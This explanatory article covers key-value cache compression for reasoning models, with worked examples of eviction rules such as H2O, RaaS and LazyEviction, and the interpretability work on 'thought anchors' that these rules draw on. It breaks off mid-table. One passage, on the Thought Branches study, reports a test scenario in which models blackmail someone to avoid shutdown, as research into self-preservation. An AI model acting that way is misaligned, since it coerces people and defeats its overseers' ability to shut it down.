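# Attention analysis of long reasoning traces and key-value cache compression

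## The memory cost of long reasoning and the question of spillover

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length, check their results, and try again when an approach fails. The text before the answer, called the reasoning trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

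While a model writes, the machine running it stores two lists of numbers for each token so far, a key and a value, in the key-value (KV) cache. The cache grows with every new token, and on long traces it takes up enough memory to limit how many requests one machine can serve. Since 2023, researchers have looked for parts of the cache that a model can do without, and many decide what to drop by analysing attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. Other researchers analyse attention to find out how a model reaches its answers, some of them hoping to make AI safer. The overlap raises a research policy question about whether work meant to explain models also speeds up their development.

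### How a transformer writes a token

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and combine information from different positions in the text. To produce a new token, the model turns the latest token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it up through the stack. In every layer, each head multiplies that vector by matrices of learned weights to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value.

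The head then compares the query with the keys of all tokens so far by taking dot products, which are large when two vectors point in the same direction. It divides each result by the square root of the vectors' length, d, so that the scores do not grow with the size of the vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

weight on token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

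The head outputs the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the text had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the value of the highest-scoring token would dominate the output. Researchers say that one token "attends to" another when this weight is large. After the last layer, the model converts its final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

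A token's key and value never change once computed, because they depend only on that token and the tokens before it. The model stores them because each new query is compared with all the earlier keys, and it discards old queries because ordinary decoding doesn't use them again. Without the stored keys and values, the model would have to recompute them for the entire text at each new token. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* that storing them makes the work per step grow in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. However, the store takes up memory, and the standard procedure never removes an entry.

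### How large the cache becomes

The size of the cache follows from the shape of the model:

cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values. "KV heads" are the sets of keys and values that each layer stores. A layer can have fewer KV heads than attention heads because several attention heads may share one set. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) uses the same formula to compare models, and it holds for any transformer that stores full keys and values.

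A common test case in compression research is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the output of its much larger R1. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, 32 attention heads, 8 KV heads and an overall dimension of 4,096 for the 8B model, which gives 128 numbers per head. Each number takes 2 bytes at the usual 16 bits. The cache stores both a key and a value for each KV head in each layer, so each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes. A trace of 32,000 tokens therefore needs about 4.2 gigabytes (GB).

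*R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on discarding repetitive parts of a trace, puts this model's cache at 4.1 GB for a trace of that length, compared with 15.5 GB for the model's weights. The difference from 4.2 GB is negligible. A direct measurement in *iS-KV* (2026) also supports the formula. The same distilled model held a cache of 4.125 GiB (gibibytes, units of 2³⁰ bytes) after 32K tokens of input and 1,024 tokens of output, which is exactly 131,072 bytes for each of the 33,792 tokens. DeepSeek's training therefore did not change the relevant dimensions of the Llama model.

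One such cache is only about a quarter of the size of the weights, and a single user would hardly notice it on a large data-centre chip. On smaller hardware, a single trace can exhaust the memory. Mao and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. Even with the weights compressed to 4 bits each, the program runs out of memory after roughly 24,000 tokens, while reasoning models routinely write 32,000 on hard problems.

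### Why memory limits decoding

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the prompt in one pass. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can load each weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. During decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time, and each step has to load all the weights and the whole cache but does little arithmetic with them. A mathematics question may be a hundred tokens long and its trace 30,000, so a reasoning model spends nearly all its time decoding.

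Singh calculates the imbalance from hardware specifications. For a single request with 16-bit weights, a decoding step performs about one arithmetic operation for each byte it loads. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. More than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity therefore goes unused, and a faster processor with the same memory would not speed up decoding.

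Operators recover some of that capacity by batching, or decoding many requests side by side. The GPU loads the weights once per step and uses them for every request in the batch, so each extra request adds output without loading the weights again. But each request has its own trace and therefore its own cache, which takes up memory and must be loaded at each step. The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, so the space left for caches limits the batch size. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes a serving system designed around this limit, which wastes less of the cache space.

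The 8B model shows what follows for compression. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and Singh calculates that with the weights in place there is room for about 488,000 tokens of cache. That is enough for fifteen traces of 32,000 tokens. Suppose now that some method halves every cache at no cost:

| Traces at once | Cache per trace | Bytes loaded per step | Tokens written per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 GB | 20 GB | 1 |
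| 1 | 2.1 GB | 18 GB | 1 |
| 15 | 4.2 GB | 79 GB | 15 |
| 15 | 2.1 GB | 48 GB | 15 |
| 30 | 2.1 GB | 79 GB | 30 |

A lone user gains about a tenth in speed, because the weights make up most of what the GPU loads. An operator with a full machine can serve thirty requests instead of fifteen without loading more per step, which doubles throughput, the number of tokens per second across all requests. Staying at fifteen requests gives a smaller gain, with each step about 1.7 times as fast. These idealised figures count only the loading of weights and caches at the end of a trace. They leave out working memory and the computation that compression requires.

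The benefit of compression therefore depends heavily on batch size. Singh estimates that the cache accounts for half of the bytes the 8B model loads in a step when a single request reaches 122,500 tokens, or when each of 32 batched requests reaches 3,800. Two teams can test the same compression method and accurately report very different gains if one uses a single request and the other uses a full batch.

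### Four ways to save

Eviction lowers the number of tokens in the formula by permanently deleting the keys and values of some of them, usually to keep each head within a fixed cache budget. The cache then stops growing, however long the trace becomes. Cai and colleagues' method is of this kind. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, a survey of the field, names irrecoverable loss of information as the main risk of eviction. Singh adds that accuracy can collapse with little warning on tasks whose answers depend on arbitrary earlier positions. An eviction rule has to predict which tokens later text will need. Most rules predict this from attention, assuming that tokens recent text has attended to will stay useful.

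Quantization stores each number in 8, 4 or even 2 bits instead of 16, so every token stays in the cache in a coarser form. Keys are harder to round than values because a few positions in the key vectors hold very large numbers, and a scale wide enough to cover those leaves hardly any resolution for the small ones. KIVI, one of the methods Singh reviews, therefore gives each position in the keys its own scale. It scales the values token by token and keeps a short window of recent tokens at full precision. The method in *iS-KV* leaves the number format alone and replaces older keys and values with a low-rank approximation, which rebuilds them from a smaller set of shared vectors. Like quantization, this makes the older tokens less precise without deleting any.

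Another approach is to keep the whole cache but read only part of it. Quest, a method from 2024, divides the cache into pages and, at every step, loads only the pages that seem most relevant to the current query for each head. A skipped page remains available at later steps, so a wrong choice does much less harm than it would under eviction. But Quest reduces only the amount of data loaded. *FlexiCache* (2025) points out that the full cache must stay on the GPU, which leaves no room for additional requests. Moving the unread pages to the computer's ordinary memory would make room, but the GPU would have to fetch them over a connection that is about fifty times slower than the H100's own memory, by Singh's figures.

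Finally, a developer can train a model whose architecture produces a smaller cache. Llama 3 does this by letting groups of attention heads share keys and values. If each of the 32 heads in the 8B model had its own set, the cache would be four times as large, and a single 32,000-token trace would need nearly 17 GB, more than the weights. DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention, in which the model compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one short vector and learns this compression during training. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), that model stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The cache still grows with every token, but more slowly. This option is open mainly to those who train models, while an operator can apply eviction, quantization or selective reading to an existing model.

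These techniques can be used together. For example, keeping half of the tokens and storing them at 2 bits per value shrinks a 16-bit cache to a sixteenth of its size. The combined error is harder to predict than the memory savings, and Singh recommends testing any combination as a whole.

### The question of spillover

Spillover here means a benefit to AI development from research done to understand models or make them safe. The term doesn't imply that the benefit is welcome. It may be a drawback of the research to someone who worries about the pace of AI and a bonus to someone who wants cheaper or better AI.

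Attention analysis is a hard case because two groups do it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, trace attention to learn which earlier steps a conclusion rests on. Engineers who want to serve models cheaply study attention to learn what they can delete, and have made their own findings. Mao and colleagues trace the compression field back to the observation, in 2023, that models spread their attention very unevenly, with about a fifth of the tokens receiving four-fifths of the weight. A compression rule that uses attention therefore may or may not derive from interpretability research. Deciding this requires checking where the idea came from and whether the rule would work as well without it.

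The kind of benefit also matters. A gain is cost-reducing if it delivers an existing level of capability for less money or memory, and frontier-advancing if it lets the most capable systems do what no system could do before, or do it sooner. Getting Qwen3-32B to finish its trace on a 24 GB GPU would be cost-reducing. That machine could then solve problems on which it used to crash, but larger machines could already run the model to the end.

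The same technique can both cut costs and advance the frontier. Cai and colleagues suggest using their method for serving models and for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many complete outputs, or rollouts, and learns from the ones that score well. A company that uses the method to answer the same questions on fewer GPUs has cut its costs. If a leading laboratory used it to sample more or longer rollouts within the same memory, and its next model was more capable or arrived earlier as a result, the method would have advanced the frontier.

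## Finding which earlier steps later text depends on

The interpretability paper *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looks for "thought anchors", sentences in a reasoning trace that have an outsized influence on what follows. It measures a sentence's influence in three ways: having the model rewrite the trace from that point, recording the attention from later text to the sentence, and blocking that attention.

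Their aim was to make reasoning models easier to understand and check. In a forum post also titled *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar suggest the method could help researchers work out why a trace omits something that shaped the answer, debug faulty reasoning, and monitor models at scale. They do not mention saving memory. The work came out of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and they describe it as preliminary.

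The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 48 layers of 40 attention heads. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. They picked ten that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, because on easier problems hardly any sentence could have changed the answer. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace per problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33 percent of the sentences, recalled facts 20 percent, plans 16 percent, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14 percent.

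### Rewriting the trace from a chosen sentence

A simple way to test a sentence's importance is to stop the model just before and just after the sentence, have it answer each time, and compare the answers. Calculations matter most by this test. But the test misses early sentences that lead to the right answer later, because the model cannot yet give that answer when it is stopped.

Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish. The researchers generate 100 rollouts from the text just before the sentence, so that the model may write something else in its place, and 100 from the text just after it. Each set gives a distribution of final answers. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

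importance = Σₐ p_without(a) × ln [p_without(a) ÷ p_with(a)]

Here a runs over the possible answers. Suppose that 80 of the 100 rollouts with the sentence end in "19" and the other 20 end in "20", while the split without the sentence is 30 to 70. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.58. If the two splits were the same, the importance would be zero.

The model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, and such a rollout doesn't show what happens without the original sentence. The researchers therefore convert each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, and count a rollout as "without" only if the cosine similarity between the old and new sentences is below the median of about 0.8 (vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1). Very few rollouts may pass this filter where the text is predictable, as when the model multiplies two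 given numbers. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates based on fewer than about ten rollouts are unreliable. Replacements for calculations differ in meaning less often than replacements for plans, so the scores for calculations are probably among the noisiest.

In one trace, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It counts four bits for each of the five digits and gets 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Resampling shows that the model's chance of ending on the right answer declines until sentence 13, where it proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. From then on, most rollouts reach 19. Forcing an immediate answer at sentence 13 misses this change because the model has not yet done the conversion.

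Across the 20 traces, plans and expressions of uncertainty had the highest average importance, well above calculations and recalled facts. The team repeated the resampling on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a common test model in compression research, and found the same pattern.

Later studies also find that a few steps have much more influence than the rest, but their results differ on which kinds of step these are. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran 50 rollouts from every step of mathematical traces by small Qwen3 models and recorded how much each step changed the chance of reaching the trace's original answer. In one trace, a sentence questioning the coordinates of a point raised that chance from 52 to 94 percent, while a similar-looking sentence about checking the problem setup had no effect. Large changes were rare. In correct traces from the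 one model they ran in thinking mode, calculations were among the steps most likely to cause one, along with expressions of uncertainty. This partly contradicts Bogdan and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because the model was much smaller and Du and colleagues did not exclude rollouts that repeated the step's meaning.

The subject matter also affects which kinds of steps are anchors. In *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied resampling to 18 invented criminal cases on which the model's verdict varied from run to run. Most of the anchors they found were recalled facts. This is plausible, because a verdict depends more on gathering evidence than on choosing a procedure, but the result comes from a five-day training project.

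A model can express an idea again after the sentence that first stated it is removed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up led by two of the *Thought Anchors* researchers, addresses this by resampling repeatedly until nothing similar to the sentence appears anywhere later in the trace. The researchers called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience, and measured its importance only in rollouts where the idea never returned. They tested the method on a scenario in which models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence looked about equally important. With the stricter method, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision. Ordinary resampling can therefore understate the importance of an idea that the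 model is likely to express again.

### Finding receiver heads

Resampling takes a lot of compute because each sentence requires a new set of complete rollouts. The model computes attention weights anyway, and Bogdan and colleagues wanted to know whether these would identify the same sentences as resampling.

The first step is to turn attention weights between tokens into weights between sentences. If sentences 2 and 8 have ten tokens each, there are 100 pairs of tokens, and the average weight over those pairs goes into row 8, column 2 of a matrix. Each attention head has its own matrix. Averaging each column over the rows at least four sentences further down then gives every sentence a score for the attention it receives from distant text. This average leaves out nearby rows because tokens attend strongly to the text just before them, regardless of its content.

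The table below does this for an invented attention head and a trace of eight sentences, with weights in thousandths. Sentence 2 could be a plan such as "convert the number to decimal". A dash marks a pair of sentences too close together to count.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From sentence 5 | 4 | – | – | – |
| From sentence 6 | 3 | 33 | – | – |
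| From sentence 7 | 2 | 30 | 4 | – |
| From sentence 8 | 3 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Column average | 3 | 30 | 3 | 3 |

This head concentrates on sentence 2. The researchers measure this concentration with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The scores 3, 30, 3 and 3 have a mean of 9.75, so the deviations are −6.75 three times and 20.25 once. Their squares average 136.7 and their fourth powers about 43,595, which gives a kurtosis of 43,595 ÷ 136.7², or 2.33. A head with the more even scores 6, 8, 10 and 12 has a kurtosis of 1.64. The gap is small because there are just four scores. With 100 scores, a head that attended to only one sentence would reach about 98.

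Heads with high kurtosis are the receiver heads. A head's kurtosis is fairly stable across problems. When the researchers split the problems into two halves, kurtosis on one half correlated with kurtosis on the other at r = .67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tend to give high scores to the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60 between their scores. The correlation is .45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this similarity is not specific to receiver heads.

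These heads attend most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks of earlier work, and little to calculations. This matches the resampling results for plans and uncertainty, but not for checks, which had low importance when the team resampled them.

To test whether the model's accuracy depends on its receiver heads, the researchers switched some of them off and ran the model on 32 problems. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. The intact model answered 64 percent of the problems correctly. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no clear difference. Accuracy was 49 percent with 256 receiver heads removed and 53 percent with 256 other heads removed, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. The gap was significant only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the total, where accuracy was 28 percent with receiver heads removed and 37 percent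 with other heads removed.

So receiver heads matter more than other heads, but most of the damage when 512 were removed came from losing that many heads of any kind. The experiment also can't show that a particular sentence was important, because switching off a head stops everything it does, including any work unrelated to the sentences it concentrates on.

It is also unclear how much receiver heads depend on reasoning training. The team gave the same traces to the ordinary Qwen model that the reasoning model was made from, and found that the top sentences received up to 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model. They found no such difference for Llama 8B. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) later compared a reasoning model with a small Llama model that had not yet been trained on its traces. Each model scored the sentences of the same mathematical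 traces using its own receiver heads, and the two rankings already correlated at 0.70. Training the small model on the traces raised the correlation only to 0.78. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect the wording or position of the sentences, which an ordinary language model also responds to.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

A high attention weight does not prove that an earlier step influenced later text, because the value vector it multiplies may be small or later layers may not use the head's output. Low weights can also mislead, since information from an early sentence may reach the answer through later sentences that restate it.

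To test influence more directly, the researchers use attention suppression. They hide one sentence from all later tokens in every head and layer, then run the model over the same trace again. For each later token, they compute the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the hidden sentence. They average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens of a later sentence to get the effect on that sentence. Since the model writes no new text, the method is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

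In the trace about 66666, suppression linked the doubt in sentence 12 about the first answer to sentence 43, which gives the conflicting answer of 19, and to sentence 66, which explains the conflict. It also linked the decimal value in sentence 32 to two later points where the model checked it. JeaniceK and colleagues ran a similar test by deleting sentences from their legal traces, and some of the strongest long-range links they found joined sentences with nearly the same wording. In those cases, the earlier sentence may simply have made it easier for the model to repeat a phrase, so links found this way need careful interpretation.

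Suppression may also disturb the model in ways that have little to do with the hidden sentence, because training never exposes it to text with missing sentences. Macar and colleagues found a related problem with edited traces. Sentences the model would not have written had small, unstable effects on its decisions, while replacements sampled from the model had much larger effects. Bogdan and colleagues recognised the risk with suppression and checked its results against resampling, which lets the model write normally.

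### How well attention predicts influence

For that comparison, Bogdan and colleagues used a version of resampling that measures effects on later sentences instead of the final answer. They calculated how much an earlier sentence increases the probability that a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability of a later sentence that began the count.

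The measurements correlated positively but weakly with one another. The figures are rank correlations, which compare the order in which two measures place the sentences, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Receiver-head scores correlated with a sentence's resampled effect on distant later text at 0.22 on average, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. They correlated with the sentence's effect under suppression at 0.19. Suppression and resampling correlated at 0.20 over all pairs of sentences, and at 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. JeaniceK and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.23 between average attention and importance for the verdict, and most of their anchors received less attention than the average sentence.

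A correlation of .22 shows that attention carries some information about influence. It can also support claims about groups of sentences, such as plans receiving more attention than calculations on average, but it is a poor basis for choosing individual sentences. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, the more attended of two sentences would have the larger effect about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Keeping the quarter of sentences with the highest attention would retain about 35 percent of the most influential quarter, compared with 25 percent for a random choice.

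The true relation may be stronger, because resampling is noisy and noise lowers a correlation. A sentence's position could also raise or lower the measured correlation, since early sentences share attention with fewer others and late ones are closer to the text that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues discuss both effects and found no sign that they undermined the results, but their only correction was to leave out nearby sentences. They still consider receiver-head scores useful as a first estimate that takes little compute. Hartman and colleagues used these scores alone to identify thought anchors, so that they could delete them from published traces and make it harder for others to train a model on the text.

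### What the answer needs and what the cache needs

Compression methods such as ThinKV have since reused these measurements, but even a perfect measure of importance to the answer would not determine which tokens an eviction rule should keep. This is because resampling removes a sentence before the model writes the rest of the trace, while eviction removes its keys and values after the model has written some of the text that depends on them.

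Sentence 13 in the trace about 66666 is important because it sends the model towards a decimal conversion. Once the conversion is complete, the model may no longer need to attend to this plan. The sentence containing the result, 419,430, should have low importance under resampling, because any rollout that follows the plan will probably produce the same number. But the model has to copy that number into the next formula, so losing it from the cache at that moment could ruin the calculation.

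Suppression is closer to eviction because it removes a sentence from text the model has already written. But it hides the whole sentence from every head for the rest of the trace, whereas an eviction rule can delete individual tokens from individual heads, and can do so after later text has used them. Suppression also measures any change in the model's predictions, including changes in wording that don't affect the answer.

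In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested which steps an answer depends on by removing steps from finished traces. They cut each trace off where it first supported the correct answer, then removed steps one at a time for as long as the model still answered correctly and the remaining text stayed plausible. Removing steps in an order based on gradients, which estimate how strongly each step affects later ones, left 18 to 31 percent of the steps. Removing them in random order left almost as few, 22 to 33 percent. Many different subsets of steps must therefore be enough to support the same answer.

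This result offers only limited support for eviction, because the procedure tested the answer after every removal and put a step back if the answer suffered. An eviction rule can't do this. However, eviction may lose less information, because the keys and values of later tokens may still contain some from the deleted step. When Nikankin and colleagues cut a step from the text, the model had to process the remaining text without ever having read that step.

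The same study suggests that a sentence's type may be a poor guide to whether it matters. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether a step was removable, and it was right at least 80 percent of the time. Its predictions were largely unrelated to a step's position, length or category. Accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 points when the classifier received activations from the step alone, without the preceding text, so whether a step matters seems to depend heavily on what the model has already written.

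Part of a trace may not affect the answer at all. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on a final answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that the remaining steps leave that answer's probability unchanged. A model still needs a cache to write those steps coherently, even though neither the steps nor their keys and values improve the answer. Stopping the reasoning once the model had settled on an answer shortened traces by up to 55 percent with a negligible effect on performance.

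## Discarding tokens by the attention they receive

Most eviction rules score tokens by the attention they receive. The rules differ mainly in how many past steps they count and which tokens they keep regardless of score. In the formulas below, aₜ(i) is the attention weight that a head gives to token i at step t.

### Rules made for long prompts

StreamingLLM, the rule in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), looks only at position. It keeps the first four tokens and a window of the w most recent ones:

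StreamingLLM score(i) = 1 if i ≤ 4 or i > t − w, and 0 otherwise

The window preserves the local context. The first four tokens stay because many heads give them a large share of attention, even when the tokens mean nothing in particular. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Deleting their keys and values makes the model much worse at predicting text, as *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes in a review of the method.

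In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trace sinks at least partly to softmax, which forces a head's weights to add up to one, so the head cannot ignore every token. When they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters without this constraint, no sinks appeared. They also found that the first token's value vector is unusually small, so the attention it receives adds little to the head's output. If a rule deletes the sink, softmax spreads its weight over the remaining tokens and the output changes. A sink is therefore worth keeping, but its high attention doesn't mean that later text uses its content.

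The method in *H2O* (2023) does take content into account. It adds up all the attention a token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with some recent ones:

H2O scoreₜ(i) = scoreₜ₋₁(i) + aₜ(i)

SnapKV, a method from 2024, scores the tokens of a long prompt just before the model starts to answer. In outline, it counts only the attention from the last w queries:

SnapKV score(i) = Σⱼ aⱼ(i), where j runs over the last w queries

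These methods do better on long prompts than on long outputs. *TriAttention* (2026) reports that on LongBench, a set of long-input tasks, the model Qwen3-8B averaged 45.2 with SnapKV and half the cache, and 47.2 with the full cache. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, the same model scored 34.6 percent with SnapKV and 57.1 percent without it. The AIME test also limited the cache much more tightly, to 2,048 tokens for traces of up to 32,768.

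SnapKV compresses only the prompt, which saves almost nothing when the prompt is a short question, so researchers who test it on reasoning have to run it repeatedly during decoding. H2O does discard tokens during decoding, but it ranks them by the total attention they have received, which favours old tokens. A token that received a weight of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps has a total of 10, and a new token that receives 0.1 at each step needs 100 steps to reach the same total. Repeated passages also cause problems because they attend to one another and raise each other's scores.

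H2O is also slow. Modern serving software computes attention with routines such as FlashAttention, which work through the cache in blocks and never write out the full set of attention weights. A rule that needs those weights, such as H2O, has to either give up the fast routine or compute the weights again. In *LongFlow*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured 47 milliseconds for attention with H2O on Qwen3-8B, compared with 8 milliseconds for their own routine, which computes attention and scores together.

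### Milestone and phoenix tokens

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity*, designed a rule specifically for short questions with long answers. They began by inspecting attention maps, which show how much each token attends to every earlier one. The maps came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model with 28 layers of 28 heads, working on 100 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. They sorted the maps into three patterns:

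- More than 70 percent showed attention only to the first tokens and the most recent ones, which is the pattern StreamingLLM assumes.
- Between 20 and 25 percent contained milestone tokens, which later text attends to strongly for a while and then never again.
- Between 1 and 2 percent contained phoenix tokens, which receive little attention for more than 128 steps and then become important again.

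Hu and colleagues compare milestones to lemmas in a proof. In one example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It works out intermediate facts and uses them to state the coordinates (3, π/2). After that, attention to the earlier facts fades, and the final answer attends only to the stated coordinates. Phoenix tokens were almost always part of the question, which the model returns to for a number or a condition.

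The percentages are rough because the researchers classified maps by eye, and 784 heads and 100 problems give 78,400 possible maps. The percentages count maps, not tokens or problems, so a pattern in 1 percent of maps could still matter on most problems.

### The timestamp rule

RaaS, the rule Hu and colleagues built on these patterns, sets a token's timestamp to the current step whenever the token receives an attention weight above a threshold α. When the cache is full, RaaS evicts the token with the oldest timestamp. A milestone token keeps getting new timestamps while the model uses it and is eventually evicted after the model stops. Phoenix tokens would be evicted during their quiet period, when their timestamps grow old, so RaaS never evicts any token of the prompt.

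The invented example below has a cache of five tokens and a threshold of 0.1. Token 1 is the question, and the model writes the other seven. Each cell gives the token's attention weight at that step, with its timestamp in brackets. A dash marks an evicted token.

| Step | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Token 7 | Token 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (1) | | | | | | | |
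| 2 | 0.60 (2) | 0.40 (2) | | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.05 (2) | 0.65 (3) | 0.30 (3) | | | | | |
| 4 | 0.05 (2) | 0.55 (4) | 0.05 (3) | 0.35 (4) | | | | |
| 5 | 0.05 (2) | 0.50 (5) | 0.05 (3) | 0.05 (4) | 0.35 (5) | | | |
| 6 | 0.05 (2) | 0.05 (5) | – | 0.05 (4) | 0.50 (6) | 0.35 (6) | | |
| 7 | 0.05 (2) | 0.05 (5) | – | – | 0.55 (7) | 0.05 (6) | 0.30 (7) | |
| 8 | 0.40 (8) | – | – | – | 0.30 (8) | 0.05 (6) | 0.05 (7) | 0.20 (8) |

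The cache is full after step 5, so RaaS must evict a token to make room for token 6. Token 1 has the oldest timestamp, but it belongs to the prompt, which is exempt, so RaaS evicts token 3, which has the next oldest. It evicts token 4 next. Token 2 is a milestone that the model used heavily until token 5 replaced it at step 5, and RaaS evicts it at step 8. At that same step the model attends to the question again, which is still in the cache only because of the exemption. H2O would have kept token 2, because its attention weights add up to 2.20 by step 7, the highest total in the cache.

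If the threshold is too low, nearly every token gets a new timestamp at every step, and if it is too high, milestones look unused. Hu and colleagues chose 0.0001, which gives roughly half the tokens a new timestamp. In a cache of 1,024 tokens, an equal share of the attention would be about 0.001, so a token counts as used even if it receives only a tenth of that.

The tested version of RaaS works on pages of 16 tokens, because evicting single tokens would leave small gaps throughout memory and checking every token's weight would rule out FlashAttention. Like Quest, it picks one representative key for each page and compares the current query with it. The result decides whether the whole page gets a new timestamp, and RaaS evicts only whole pages. One useful token can therefore keep 15 useless ones in the cache, or be missed and evicted with them.

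### How RaaS performed

Hu and colleagues tested four small models with caches of 64 to 1,024 tokens, using 200 questions each from MATH-500, AIME and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. RaaS and Quest were the most accurate of the compressed methods, and 1,024 tokens were generally enough to match the full cache. H2O and StreamingLLM did much worse. RaaS also fell behind at the smallest budgets, because the question took up most of the cache and left little room for the reasoning.

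RaaS improves on Quest in memory use. Hu and colleagues gave Mistral Math 7B a prompt of 128 tokens and had it write up to 8,000 more. Memory use grew steadily with the full cache and with Quest, which deletes nothing, but levelled off with RaaS once the trace reached the budget. RaaS and Quest were about equally fast. The researchers expected the smaller cache to raise throughput but did not measure this.

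Discarding the wrong tokens can also make a trace longer. With H2O and a cache of 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ran to its limit of about 4,000 tokens on every MATH-500 problem. It started correctly, lost track of its reasoning, tried again and got stuck. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of milestones. That is plausible, but a cache this small also loses most other tokens, and they did not test deleting only the milestones.

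The test was fairly easy by the standards of current reasoning models, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped at about 4,000 tokens and a cache of 1,024 tokens therefore held at least a quarter of any trace. For long prompts, Hu and colleagues recommend using Quest on the prompt and RaaS only on the output, because protecting the whole prompt would use up the budget.

### Waiting for attention to return

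In *LazyEviction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that tokens outside the question also regain importance after a quiet period. They found this recurrence in over 80 percent of attention maps from a distilled Llama model. Hu and colleagues report only 1 to 2 percent for phoenix tokens, mostly because the definitions differ. Zhang and colleagues count any gap of more than one step, while a phoenix token has to go unused for more than 128. Most gaps were short. When a distilled Qwen model solved MATH-500 problems with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens, 80 percent of the tokens never went more than 175 steps between uses.

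LazyEviction therefore records the longest gap between uses for each token, as well as the time of last use. It gives a token a high score if its current gap is short by its own standards:

score(i) = exp(−steps since last use ÷ longest gap) + 1 ÷ longest gap

The second term favours tokens that the model uses often, and a token that has not been used since the model wrote it scores zero. Suppose one token was last used 50 steps ago and its longest gap between uses is 100 steps, while another was last used 20 steps ago and its longest gap is 5. Their scores are 0.62 and 0.22, so LazyEviction would evict the second token first, whereas RaaS would evict the first because its timestamp is older. LazyEviction also evicts tokens in batches every W steps and always keeps the latest W tokens, so that a pattern of use has time to emerge for new tokens.

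Zhang and colleagues compared these rules on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the cache size set to half the average length of a question and its answer. TOVA, an older method, evicts the token with the lowest attention at the current step.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
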